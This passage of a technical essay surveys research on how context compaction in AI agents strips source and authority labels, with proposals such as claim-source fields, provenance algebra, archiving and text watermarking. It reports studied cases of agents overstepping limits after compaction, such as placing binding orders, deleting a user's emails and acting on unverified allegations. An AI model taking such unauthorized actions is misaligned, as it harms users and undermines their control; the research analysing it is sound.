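An agent's own actions can also be recorded as permissions. When Cerruti and colleagues fed a log of the agent's decisions back into its history, the memory writers created 171 permission records that cited only that log. With neutral messages in its place, they created four. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three points, and the larger effect was that agents carried out fewer legitimate requests. The same confusion seems possible in compaction summaries, which also mix what the agent did with what the user allowed.

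Deleting every record that cited an unapproved source reduced unauthorized actions from 23.5 to 7.3 percent, but it also reduced legitimate actions from 93.1 to 53.2 percent. The deletion removed many valid permissions because they also cited a colleague who had no power to grant them.

Two other studies tested compaction within a run, but they examined lost rules rather than claims that lost their source. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None did while the rule was in view. After a model had compacted the history into a short summary, they broke it in 30 percent of runs. In a sample of 81 runs, agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary kept it, but broke it in 40 percent of the 63 where the summary dropped it.

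Where a rule came from affected whether it survived compaction. Compaction caused no extra violations of rules in the system message, which the harness preserves, but it raised the violation rate by 50 points for rules the user gave as standing instructions. Chen set tight word limits on the summaries, so longer summaries would probably lose fewer rules.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled whether summaries included the limits on an agent's authority. Across four simulated settings, five models never overstepped those limits when the summary included them, but did so in 87 percent of runs when it left them out. In the purchasing setting, agents that were supposed only to prepare an order placed a binding one in 80 percent of runs. This is strong evidence that a missing limit can cause unauthorized actions. But because the researchers deleted the limits on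 purpose and chose settings with high failure rates, it doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

Fortune (2026) reported a real case in which an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, began deleting Yue's emails without permission. Yue had told it "don't action until I tell you to", which had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's own diagnosis, in a post that Willison reprints, is that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost.

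These studies give good evidence that agents act on whatever permissions their shortened context seems to give them. None of them measured how often ordinary compaction restates an allegation as fact and an agent then acts on it, so the evidence on that is much weaker.

### The decision in the invoice case

Suppose the agent has matched almost all the invoices when the harness compacts its history. One invoice from the supplier is still open, and another is missing from the files. The user writes, "Pay the open invoice if everything is in order. If not, do what's needed." The agent can release payments, block a supplier's account and send email.

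A summary with labels might contain this:

> An unsigned email alleges that the supplier pays kickbacks to someone in purchasing. Nobody has checked this. The ledger showed three payments just under the approval limit on May 6 at 10:14. The agent guesses that someone split them on purpose. The user said on May 6 not to contact any supplier without asking first.

The summary without labels is the sentence from the beginning of the case:

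> The supplier pays kickbacks, had three payments split to stay under the approval limit, and must not be contacted.

The two summaries make different actions look reasonable:

| | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Open invoice | hold it briefly and ask the user | refuse to pay a corrupt supplier |
| Supplier's account | leave it open, since an allegation and a guess don't justify blocking it | block it as part of "what's needed" |
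| Kickback claim | tell the user that an unsigned email makes it | report it to the head of purchasing as fact |
| Missing invoice | ask the user for permission to request a copy | never request one, because of the apparent ban on contact |

Labels don't guarantee that an agent will choose the better actions. Claude Sonnet recognized that nobody had verified Alice's clearance and still granted access, and an agent could misread "do what's needed" even with every label in place. But without labels, even a careful agent would have reason to choose the worse actions, because the user has given it general permission to deal with problems and its summary presents the kickbacks as an established problem.

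Even if the allegation is true, the agent without labels had no authority to block the account, and its report may have warned the person taking the kickbacks. If the allegation is false, an honest supplier goes unpaid and a colleague comes under suspicion because of an anonymous email. In either case, the agent with labels causes a short delay while the user answers a question.

It can also use the time to look for a second source, as Kwon's agents did with the staff directory. If the delivery notes show three separate deliveries, the three payments may be innocent, though someone could still be paying kickbacks. The agent without labels can open the delivery notes too, but its summary gives it no reason to.

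## Writing source labels into summaries and reports

Summarizers can easily cut source labels because English puts them in optional words such as "reportedly" or "according to an email". The simplest remedy is to move the label from the sentence into its own required field. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) proposes four fields: the claim, its source, its certainty and the date when it held. The certainty field is set to "asserted", "hedged", "rumor" or "unverified".

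Kwon compares this to languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark how they know something. A harness can make the source field just as hard to avoid through constrained decoding, which restricts a model to text that fits a template. The model must then write something in the field, but the entry can still be wrong.

### The invoice summary in fields

Here is the invoice case in this form:

```
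CLAIM: the supplier pays kickbacks to someone in purchasing
SOURCE: unsigned email
CERTAINTY: unverified
AS_OF: March 4

CLAIM: three payments fell just under the approval limit
SOURCE: ledger query
CERTAINTY: asserted
AS_OF: May 6, 10:14

CLAIM: someone split the payments on purpose
SOURCE: the agent's guess
CERTAINTY: hedged
AS_OF: May 6, 10:16

CLAIM: do not contact suppliers without asking first
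SOURCE: the user
CERTAINTY: asserted
AS_OF: May 6, 9:02
```

The claims take 29 words, and the labels and field names add 40, for a total of 69. The same case took 55 words in labelled prose and 19 in the single unlabelled sentence. Putting the field names only at the top of a table would bring the total to 57 words. Many routine facts come from a few tool calls, so a harness could also save space by listing facts from the same call under one shared label.

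Four fields aren't quite enough for this case. The email's sender states the allegation without a hedge and nobody has checked it, so "asserted" and "unverified" both fit. Separate fields for hedging and verification status would fix this. The user's instruction also needs a field for authority.

### Sixty claims written both ways

Kwon tested whether fields survive compression better than the same information in parentheses. The test used sixty claims about subjects such as project work, medicine, news and scheduling, each written in both forms. For the kickback email, the two forms would be:

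```
The supplier pays kickbacks
SOURCE: unsigned email
CERTAINTY: unverified

The supplier pays kickbacks (per unsigned email; unverified)
```

A model received one version along with seven unrelated notes, such as the time of a weekly meeting, and had to compress all eight into 25 words or, in a harder setting, 12. The other notes and their order were the same for both versions. In a separate call, the same model saw only the compressed text and the claim to look for. It judged whether the text presented the claim as fact, presented it with some qualification or left it out. The table shows how often the qualification survived:

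| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, sixty new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written as fields | 30.3% | 56.1% | 28.6% |
| Written in parentheses | 14.4% | 40.8% | 13.1% |
| Claims that did better as fields | 37 | 30 | 38 |
| Claims that did better in parentheses | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The last column shows a replication. Kwon had found almost no effect with the first ten claims and then written fifty more, so Kwon could have chosen claims that happened to work. Before running the replication, Kwon therefore published the new claims and predicted a difference of 8 to 25 points. The measured difference was 15.6 points.

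Fields helped, but the qualification still disappeared in about 70 percent of Haiku's attempts and 44 percent of Sonnet's, often because the whole claim was left out. In 360 attempts with fields, Haiku left the claim out 199 times, kept it with its qualification 109 times, and stored it as plain fact 52 times. Among the claims Haiku kept, about a third lost their qualification with fields, compared with about 60 percent with parentheses. For Sonnet, the shares were roughly one in seven with fields and more than one in three with parentheses.

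These rates come from extreme compression. A budget of 12 words for eight notes leaves one or two words for each, whereas a compaction summary can run to thousands of words. With looser budgets, Kwon found only a small difference and doesn't claim an effect.

The models also graded their own summaries, which could have biased the results, but fields also did better under a word-list checker that uses no model. Kwon labelled 50 of the compressed texts by hand without knowing which form they came from, and agreed with the model on 43.

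### Plain statements survive better than long ones

The field version is slightly longer than the one in parentheses, so its length might explain the result. To test this, Kwon added a sentence with no information about the source, "Filed with the rest", to the version in parentheses. This made it the longest of the six forms tested, but the extra length didn't help on either model. Adding the words "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY" to information already on separate lines raised retention by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet.

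Full sentences such as "This came from an unsigned email. It is unverified." did about as well as the fields on both models, though the test was too small to show that the two forms are equally good. The practical advice is to state the source and the doubt outright, in fields or sentences, rather than in an aside.

Fields have another advantage, which is that ordinary software can check them. Kwon's earlier checker missed about half of the attributions in ordinary prose. For fields, a program can apply three simple rules:

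- If the original hedges, the certainty can't be "asserted".
- If the original names a speaker, the source can't be empty.
- If the original gives a date, the date can't be empty.

The program can still miss a hedge in the original, so it will sometimes accept a rumor that the model has labeled "asserted".

Restoring lost hedges may not work. In a pilot with ten sessions, Kwon had software flag missing hedges in an agent's notes and prompt the model to restore them. The model repaired eight notes, usually by adding a phrase such as "(per informal report)", but the next compression removed the additions. The repairs changed none of the final results and increased input tokens by 23 percent.

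Fields did poorly when sources disagreed. Three of the six claims on which fields did worst had conflicting sources. In one of Kwon's examples, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin. With only one source field, the writer had to describe the disagreement in a phrase, which fields are meant to prevent. Writing a separate record for each source's version might solve this, but Kwon didn't test it.

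### Labels on reports between agents

Labels can make a large difference when one model writes for another. Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o groups of invented web pages that all relied on one weak source. When they asked directly about the evidence, GPT-4o judged 97 of 100 cases correctly. When they passed only its written summary to the next step, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3.

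When the verdicts were correct, four inexpensive OpenAI models presented none of 400 weakly sourced claims as established and accepted all 384 well-sourced ones. Writing the verdict as a standard sentence worked as well as putting it in a data field, which fits Kwon's result for full sentences.

Giving a model the raw evidence was much less effective than giving it the verdict. Jiao and colleagues tried both with the model that most often presented weakly sourced claims as established. It still did so for 22 of 30 claims when they described which pages cited which, but for none when they gave it the verdict.

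A subagent's report needs one more field, for sources that the subagent found but didn't read. The report about the supplier's director could include this record:

```
CLAIM: no ties to the purchasing department found
SOURCE: one business directory page from 2021
NOT READ: commercial register (access refused); article on new management
```

The orchestrator could then see that the search had missed the best sources. Since the harness logged the error, it could list the refused page in the report without relying on the subagent to mention it.

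### Separating evidence from claims

Source monitoring is psychologists' term for how people work out where a memory came from, such as whether they saw something happen or only imagined it. Both people and language models make mistakes at this. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for items they had imagined, models were as certain about invented sources as about correct ones, which matches earlier findings in people. It is therefore risky for a harness to omit the label and rely on the model to remember the source later.

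Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, applied the idea of source monitoring to a memory system called MemIR. It stores three types of item separately:

- Evidence consists of word-for-word passages from a conversation.
- Cues are names, times and events that help the system find relevant passages.
- Claims are statements that a model writes from the evidence, and only these count as facts.

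Every cue and claim must satisfy this condition:

```
∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S
```

Here x is the cue or claim, sup(x) is the set of passages that support it, and S is the set of all stored passages. The condition requires at least one stored passage to support each cue or claim. When a search finds a name or a passage, MemIR follows its links to related claims and discards any result that leads to no claim. In one example, a plan mentioned in a conversation was later moved from 3 PM to 4 PM. MemIR retrieved both claims, answered with the 4 PM one and kept the 3 PM one as history.

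On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about long conversations, MemIR scored 48.3 out of 100 on average, and the next best system scored 40.7. On questions where the conversation contradicted itself, the scores were 32.3 and 20.6. On another benchmark, LoCoMo, a judge model rated MemIR highest in three of four categories. In the fourth, which requires combining several facts, MemIR scored 70.2 and the best system scored 74.8.

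Neither benchmark has a category for identifying who made a claim, and MemIR's instructions may make this harder. They tell the model to avoid sentences built around words such as "said" and to write "the underlying fact" instead. So "a colleague said the supplier pays kickbacks" would become "the supplier pays kickbacks". The original passage stays attached, but the agent has to read it to learn that the claim is hearsay. The support condition doesn't help, since an unsigned email counts as support for its own allegation.

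### When one sentence merges several claims

Suppose a summary contains the sentence "Someone split three payments to hide kickbacks". The three payments are recorded in the ledger, the claim that someone split them is the model's guess, and the claim about kickbacks comes from the email. If the source field is "ledger, email", the whole sentence seems as reliable as the ledger.

Writing one claim per record fixes most of this. But a conclusion can depend on several sources, and a list of them doesn't show whether it needs them all or any one is enough. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) solved this problem for databases by giving each piece of data a letter and combining the letters as in algebra. A product means the result needs both pieces, and a sum means either is enough.

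Suppose that E is the kickback email, L is the ledger and B is a bank statement showing the same three payments. Either L or B is enough to establish the payments. Suppose also that the conclusion about hiding kickbacks needs both the payments and the email:

```
payments:           L + B
hiding kickbacks:   (L + B)·E  =  L·E + B·E
```

To remove a source, the software replaces its letter with 0:

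| | All sources | Without the email (E = 0) | Without the ledger (L = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three payments fell just under the limit | L + B | L + B | B |
| Someone split them to hide kickbacks | L·E + B·E | 0 | B·E |

The conclusion still has support without the ledger, but not without the email. The list "email, ledger, bank statement" wouldn't show this difference. A result of 0 means only that no recorded support is left.

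A semiring is a set of values with addition and multiplication that follow the familiar rules of arithmetic, but it doesn't need subtraction or division. Software can therefore use the same expression to answer different questions by changing the values and operations. In one version from Tannen's *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (2017), each source has a confidence score. A product multiplies the scores, and a sum takes the larger one. If L is 0.99, B is 0.95 and E is 0.3, the payments get 0.99 from the ledger, but the conclusion about kickbacks gets only about 0.3 because it also depends on the weak email.

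Another version handles access to secret data. A result that requires two sources gets the stricter of their classifications, while a result that can be derived in two alternative ways gets the less strict one. A harness could treat authority similarly, so that any conclusion that requires the email inherits the limits on the email's use.

The algebra can also reveal double counting. If three subagents base their reports on one email, the combined support is E + E + E, or 3E. If they use three different emails, it is E₁ + E₂ + E₃. In the original paper, Green and colleagues give one result the expression 2r² + rs, which means that the database can derive it in three ways. Two of them use r twice, and one uses r and s.

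### Why a model's sentences don't come with a formula

A database can build these expressions automatically because each operation has a fixed meaning. When it joins two tables, each row of the result needs a row from both, and when it merges two lists, a row from either is enough. A language model, however, writes a sentence from everything in its context window, and no step marks which passages were necessary.

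The harness records that the email and the ledger were both in view, but not whether the conclusion depended on them. If it treated every source in view as necessary, withdrawing any one of them would remove every sentence. If it treated any one source as enough, withdrawing the email would remove almost none. The email may also make deliberate splitting more likely without being necessary to the guess, and neither a sum nor a product describes that partial support well.

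One possible solution is to have the model write a formal program instead of a sentence. *PAGR* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) describes software that turns retrieved passages into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Running the program leaves a record of which rules it used and which passages they came from, but a rule may still misrepresent its passage. For example, the program may state as fact that a supplier pays kickbacks when the passage only alleges it. The record would then link conclusions to the right passage, even though the passage doesn't establish them.

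### Labels from the model and labels from the harness

For ordinary text, the model usually has to declare what a claim rests on. Wang and colleagues distinguish such declared links from links that the harness logs and links that someone infers afterwards. The harness can log that a search returned an email, but whether the email supports a conclusion is a matter of judgment. The parts of a source label divide along similar lines:

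| | What the harness can log | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | which user, tool or agent supplied the message | who wrote a text quoted inside it |
| Route | every call and handoff in the run | whether the source was a witness or repeated hearsay |
| Time | when the message arrived | when the source made the claim |
| Hedge | nothing | how sure the source sounds |
| Verification status | whether a check ran and what it returned | whether the check covered this claim |
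| Authority | the message's role and any rule for the tool | whether a permission covers this action |
| Independence | whether two agents opened the same document | whether two documents share an earlier source |

The harness's entries are reliable but coarse, because a message's role alone can't distinguish the kickback email from the ledger rows. A badly designed rule can also cause the same mistake every time it runs.

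The model can make the finer distinctions but may get them wrong. In a test by Jiao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini called 41 of 60 secondhand reports firsthand, even though its input listed who had told whom. Some small open models made the opposite mistake and labelled nearly everything hearsay.

A system called Tether combines the two approaches. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on agents that publish software and other items after verifying them. An agent may remember that a program passed its check because the program's signing key was valid. Weeks later, a user mentions that somebody has revoked the key, without naming the program. The memory was accurate when the agent stored it, but it is now wrong.

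Tether has the model add a field called "derived_from" whenever it records a passed check, listing the items the result depends on. When the agent later needs the result, ordinary software follows these links through the whole memory. If any item has failed, the software shows the result as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. A plain list is enough here because an item passes only if everything it depends on passes, so every result would be a single product in the algebra above.

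With ordinary memory, the agent published 62 percent of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on, compared with 0.3 percent with Tether. When the agent saw the related records and had to work out the consequences itself, it published 2.6 percent, so software seems to apply the links more reliably than the model does.

These results depend on the model's recording the links. In a further test, Wang and colleagues varied when the user explained what depended on what:

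| When the user explained the dependency | Links recorded | Failing items published |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| One checking session earlier | 84% | 9.4% |
| Two checking sessions later | 66% | 22.1% |

The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when every link was in place, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The model omitted some links but recorded no false ones. This is good evidence for writing labels before compaction removes the source. It is weaker evidence about harder judgments, because the simulated users stated each dependency outright and the items had unique names and version numbers.

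A source label is also more reliable if the harness stores it separately from the text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between what a text claims about its own origin and an origin established outside the text. If the kickback email contains the words "confirmed by accounting", a summarizer might copy them into the verification field, even though accounting never saw the email. A label stored separately can't change in this way. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes a memory format in which the platform also signs the label cryptographically. The signature can show that nobody has altered the label since it was signed, but a label that was wrong at that point will still pass the check.

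A sensible division of work is for the harness to number each message as it arrives and store its tool, role and time. The model then writes the claim and the number of the message it came from, and the harness copies in the rest:

```
CLAIM: the supplier pays kickbacks     written by the model
MESSAGE: 118                           chosen by the model
HEDGE: none                            judged by the model
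CHECKED: no                            judged by the model
TOOL: mailbox search                   copied by the harness
OBTAINED: May 6                        copied by the harness
```

Software can reject a record that has no message number or gives one that doesn't exist. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents' memories, uses a similar rule. It marks memories for review if they have too little provenance, and blocks them when its provenance check is on. The model can still choose the wrong message or overlook a hedge, but it can't cite a ledger query that never ran. But if it enters the ledger query's number by mistake, the harness will copy in an accurate description of the wrong source, and the kickback claim will look better supported than it did without a label.

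## Keeping the original evidence within reach

A message number such as 118 is also a pointer if the harness has kept the message. An agent that doubts the kickback claim can open message 118 and read the unsigned email. If it finds a ledger query there instead, the model cited the wrong source. Reopening the original gets around the limit set by the data-processing inequality, but the agent has to follow the pointer to benefit.

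### Archiving a result and reopening it

Franke (2026), in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, built a version of this for single tool results:

1. After reading some results, the model chooses the ones it no longer needs in full and writes a short note for each.
2. The harness stores the original text, images and source information. It then puts the note and an archive reference where the result was, and leaves the tool call in place.
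3. If the model later asks for the reference, the harness returns the stored original as a new tool result at the end of the conversation.

In the invoice case, the transcript might then contain this:

```
CALL     mailbox search for the supplier's name
RESULT   archived as a7
         note: email says the supplier pays kickbacks
```

The note omits "unsigned" and "unchecked", just as a summary might. But it still appears under a mailbox search in the tool role, so the agent can see roughly where the claim came from and can use a7 to retrieve the whole email. The model can archive only tool results, so the user's instruction about suppliers stays word for word and the model's guess about split payments stays in the assistant role. This protection ends if the harness also compacts the conversation.

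Franke used one model, GLM-5.3-flash, to compare archiving with keeping the full history. In the main case, the agent fixed a failing online checkout and then started an unrelated task on a currency service. In another case, called Planroom, it built an application in several phases.

| | Full history | Archiving |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout and currency: last prompt, in tokens | 912,492 | 231,951 |
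| Checkout and currency: all input tokens | 45.8 million | 23.0 million |
| Checkout and currency: estimated cost | $4.38 | $1.28–1.44 |
| Checkout and currency: time | 29 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Planroom: last prompt, in tokens | 265,965 | 283,105 |
| Planroom: estimated cost | $3.46 | $3.51–3.58 |
| Planroom: time | 32 minutes | 24 minutes |

Both checkout fixes passed their two tests, but neither agent fully completed the currency task. The agent replaced 26 results, totaling 2.2 million characters, with notes averaging about 370 characters.

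Much of the saving seems to come from one accident in the full-history run. Shortly before that agent finished the checkout fix, a browser search returned 2.5 million characters, and the harness sent them again with each of the next 47 or so requests. At four characters per token, that result would account for nearly 30 million input tokens, more than the difference between the two runs. Archiving is designed for this situation, but an agent that never receives such a large output may save nothing. In Planroom, the agent archived 34 results and removed only about 70,000 characters.

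The other experiments were also small. In six sessions on one programming task, archiving always gave a smaller final prompt, and the agents passed about as many tests with or without it. On a design task, archiving used 63 percent fewer tokens but scored 4 out of 12, compared with 6 for the full history. These results show that archiving can save many tokens, but they are too few to establish how often it does or how much it lowers quality.

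### Removing what the agent can find again

In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) describe Context Window Lifecycle (CWL), a method that removes old text from the prompt without summarizing or archiving it. It relies on the agent to look things up again.

As it works, the agent marks the start and end of each episode and labels it as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them. For each action, it lists the explorations it depends on. When the prompt exceeds its budget, ordinary software removes finished episodes, starting with the oldest action. It removes an exploration only after every action that depends on it is gone. Within an episode, it removes reasoning first, then search results, then smaller outputs such as file contents, and finally the rest. It never removes a user's message.

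The dependency rule helps preserve source labels. If the agent puts the open invoice on hold because of the kickback email, the email stays in view for at least as long as the record of the hold. The rule fails if the agent does not list the email.

Semenov and Dorofeev gave GPT-5.4 a budget of 80,000 tokens and had it do all the tasks of a benchmark in one session. For comparison, it also did each task in a new session:

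| Average score (%) | One session with CWL | New session for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0, 89 tasks | 68.25 | 68.40 |
| SWE Bench Lite, 50 tasks | 43.00 | 40.00 |
| Recovery Bench | 66.80 | 69.75 |
| LongCLI Bench | 20.00 | 20.00 |

The longest sessions processed about 80 million tokens. With only three to five runs per benchmark, these differences could easily be chance. The result shows that leftovers from earlier tasks didn't interfere with the agent's work. It is a weak test of whether the agent kept the evidence it needed, because an agent can solve each Terminal Bench task without remembering the earlier ones.

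A case study with linked tasks comes closer to answering that question, but it covers only three software projects, each run once per method. CWL cost 23 percent less than ordinary compaction. In the Linux project, compaction dropped details of the agent's earlier code, so the agent had to look them up before building on them. The CWL agent still had those details, though it later got stuck setting up an emulator and needed a person's help.

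With a budget of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because agents explored the same code again. So agents go back for missing information when they need it to continue, and in these tests they could because the code was still on disk.

### What agent products keep

Claude Code keeps the full transcript on disk after compaction. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation for a tool that reads these transcripts, reports that on one developer's machine Claude Code only appended to transcripts and wrote a boundary record at each compaction. All 27 boundary records on that machine included a pointer to the last message before the compaction. *claude code session continuation* (2026) reproduces a boundary record.

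That pointer is for software, but the summary also gives the agent the transcript's location, according to *Postcompact*, an add-on for Claude Code. The add-on has a subagent read the transcript and recover what the summary left out, including the reasons for decisions and the user's warnings. Claude Code also saves any tool result longer than about 50,000 characters to a file and shows the model a short preview with the file's location, according to *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, an independent analysis.

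The harness in *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of an agent for company use, saves the old context to a file after compaction, and the agent can search the file or read chosen lines. Hermes summarizes by default, and users must switch on a plugin to get lossless context, according to Nous Research's *context compression and caching*.

A pointer to a whole transcript is much less useful than a pointer from each claim to its source message. With only the transcript, an agent checking the kickback claim would have to search a long file for "kickback", and it might find its own later remarks before the email. It would also have to doubt the claim before it thought to search, whereas a message number beside the claim at least reminds the agent that there is a source to open.

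### Building a summary from located quotations

CAMS, short for Claim-Anchored Multi-document Summarization, attaches a pointer to every sentence. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, developed it for news articles. It has five stages:

1. **Extraction.** A language model breaks each document into single claims. For each one, it writes the claim so that it makes sense alone and copies the words that support it. Ordinary software finds those words in the document and stores their position. It discards the claim if it can't find them.
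2. **Grouping.** Software groups claims with similar meanings, and a second model confirms that each claim in a group implies the others. It also looks for claims that contradict each other. Each group gets an identifier that leads to all its passages.
3. **Selection.** A small trained model scores the groups by importance and by how well their own passages support them. The software then picks groups one at a time, with a penalty for repeating what it has already picked.
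4. **Rewriting.** The language model turns the chosen claims into prose and must end every sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used.
5. **Verification.** Another model checks that the cited passages support the sentence as a whole and each separate fact in it. If a sentence fails, the software tries up to two repairs and then deletes it.

Here is how the kickback email might pass through, with invented wording:

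```
claim:      The supplier pays kickbacks to someone in purchasing.
quotation:  "they pay someone in purchasing"
position:   message 118, characters 212 to 241
group:      g3
sentence:   The supplier pays kickbacks to someone in purchasing [g3].
```

The model copies a phrase instead of stating its position, because models count characters badly and sometimes invent locations. Copying is easier, and software can check the copy.

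### What CAMS guarantees

Write G(y) for the identifiers at the end of sentence y, and SPANS(g) for the passages in group g. CAMS guarantees that:

```
G(y) ≠ ∅  for every sentence y in the summary
SPANS(g) ≠ ∅  for every g in G(y)
```

Every sentence in the output is linked to at least one real passage, however badly the models perform, because the software deletes any sentence without a valid identifier and looks up the passages in a stored table. A harness with this rule could not return the uncited sentences that Hirsch and colleagues found in deep research systems.

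The guarantee doesn't extend to whether the passage supports the sentence. Guan lists five ways in which it may not, and measured how often each stage goes wrong:

| Error | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| The claim misreads its own quotation | 10% of claims, 6% after filtering |
| The model adds a wrong name, time or place to make the claim stand alone | 12% |
| The software finds the same words in the wrong part of the document | 4% |
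| The software groups claims that mean different things | 3% over-merging; 10% of grouped pairs didn't match |
| The checking model misjudges the evidence | 19% of the contradictions it reported were false, and it missed 35% of real ones |

The last row measures the search for contradictions, so it is only a rough guide to errors in checking sentences. Three annotators provided a more direct measure by judging 255 claims from each of three systems while seeing only the cited text. One comparison system cites whole passages, and the other, Attribute First, selects short passages before it writes.

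| | Whole passages | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims fully supported by the cited text | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Average time to check a claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Conflicts between sources that the summary shows | 18% | 22% | 61% |

Even with the guarantee, about one claim in nine cited text that didn't fully support it. Much of the time saved comes from shorter citations, which Attribute First also has.

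When two or more documents supported a claim, CAMS found 64 percent of them and Attribute First found 38 percent. Without its grouping stage, CAMS found only 31 percent. Showing conflicts also addresses a problem with Kwon's single source field. In one of Guan's examples, a drug company blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, but investigators traced it to the company's own plant. CAMS can link each version to its article, while the whole-passage system gave only the company's version.

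Guan also tested whether the system has to attach the pointers before it writes. When citations were added afterwards, using the same claims and groups, 11 percent of sentences had none. The citations that were added were nearly as accurate, at 79 percent compared with 84 percent when pointers were attached first, so attaching them early mostly prevents missing citations. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested the older approach of adding links afterwards on summaries by GPT-3.5. Linking was easier when the model had paraphrased sentences copied from the documents than when it had summarized the documents freely.

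CAMS costs about eight times as much as having a model write the summary in one call, and takes 65 seconds longer. It saves a person 22 seconds on each claim they check, so checking three claims makes up for the delay. Most of the cost comes from extraction, and that cost grows with the amount of text. Guan's news stories averaged about 1,200 words, far less than an agent reads between compactions.

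Nobody has tested CAMS on agent transcripts, and two of its design choices would cause problems there. The verification stage checks whether the passage supports the sentence. The kickback email says without qualification that the supplier pays someone, so "The supplier pays kickbacks" would pass, even though the sentence doesn't mention that the source is an anonymous email. A reader who opens the passage will find out, but one who sees only the identifier may well find the claim more convincing than if it had no identifier.

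CAMS also scores a claim as more important when it appears in more documents. If several web pages copy one forum post about a town's founding, the grouping stage will combine the copies under one identifier and raise the claim's score. This is sensible for choosing what belongs in a news summary, but using the score to measure evidence would count the same source several times, which provenance is meant to prevent.

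### Records of who did what

Pointers are useful only if the records they lead to are kept. Transcripts can serve as those records, including for subagents. On the machine that Apache SkyWalking examined, each subagent had its own transcript file, marked with the parent session's identifier. In the search for the supplier's director, an orchestrator that opened the subagent's file would find what the report left out, including the commercial register's refusal and the unread article about new management. It would probably not find the doubt about the directory's age, because the subagent's reasoning included it and Claude Code usually leaves the reasoning text empty.

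A transcript also shows only what the agent's software reported. If a subagent writes a command to compare the ledger with the bank statements, the transcript shows the command even if the program never started. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes software that also monitors the computer for processes, file changes and network connections, then connects these observations with the agent software's reports in one graph. It labels each link as reported by a tool, observed on the computer or inferred by the software.

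To connect a command with a process, ExecWeave looks for matching processes in the few seconds after the command. If it finds exactly one, it draws a link and marks it as inferred. If it finds several, it draws none. It still links the wrong process when it misses the right one and finds only a similar one.

Such misses are common for short programs. ExecWeave detected a program lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and never when it checked every half second. Monitoring also increased the running time of three test workloads by between 62 and 409 percent. Wong and Chen tested the whole system on only one real agent run. Even a correct record that a program opened the bank file wouldn't prove that it compared the payments.

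### Marking the text itself

Records don't help when someone copies an agent's text into an email without the transcript. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Implicit Execution Tracing, that puts information about the writer into the choice of words. Each agent has a secret key. Whenever the model chooses its next token, the software slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, in a pattern that depends on the key.

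An auditor who holds all the keys can then test each stretch of text against each agent:

```
f(t, a) = (1/w) · [x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)]
```

Here x_j(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's pattern, and w is the length of the stretch, usually 64 tokens. The average is close to zero for the wrong agents and positive for the right one. The auditor marks a boundary wherever the leading agent changes.

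In conversations among four to six agents, all running the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.1, given only the text, assigned 19 to 32 percent correctly. The marks had no clear effect on accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics.

The method works only if every agent applies its mark honestly, someone keeps a register of the keys, and whoever runs the model allows the change in probabilities. Rewriting also weakens the marks. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about 5 percent, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. Nian and colleagues expect heavier rewriting to reduce accuracy more.

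That last limit is decisive for tracing claims through summaries. A summarizer chooses its own words, so the summary carries the summarizer's mark and little or none of the earlier writer's. The method could show that an orchestrator copied a subagent's sentence word for word, but if the orchestrator rephrased it, the mark would point to the orchestrator. The mark also identifies only the agent that wrote the words, not the email or ledger they were based on.

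### Whether anyone opens the source

There is little evidence that agents use their archives. In Franke's main case, the agent reopened none of the 26 results it had archived. It may not have needed them, and Franke says the test doesn't show whether recovery works. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file, and their agents did no better with it.

Agents under CWL did go back to code they had lost, but they couldn't continue without it. An agent that has lost a label has no such need to go back, because it can use a note such as "the supplier pays kickbacks" without opening a7. So an archive will probably help least with the errors that worry us most.

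The chance of catching such an error is a product, in which each step assumes the one before:

```
P(caught) = P(original exists) × P(agent opens it) × P(agent reads it correctly)
```

Suppose the harness keeps 99 percent of originals, and the agent opens one in ten and reads 90 percent of those correctly. The agent would then catch about 9 percent of errors. Perfect storage would add only a tenth of a percentage point. Opening half of the originals would raise the figure to about 45 percent. Developers could measure the share of originals opened fairly easily. The harness in *Building an internal agent* already logs which lines of each file the agent has read, though the account gives no totals.

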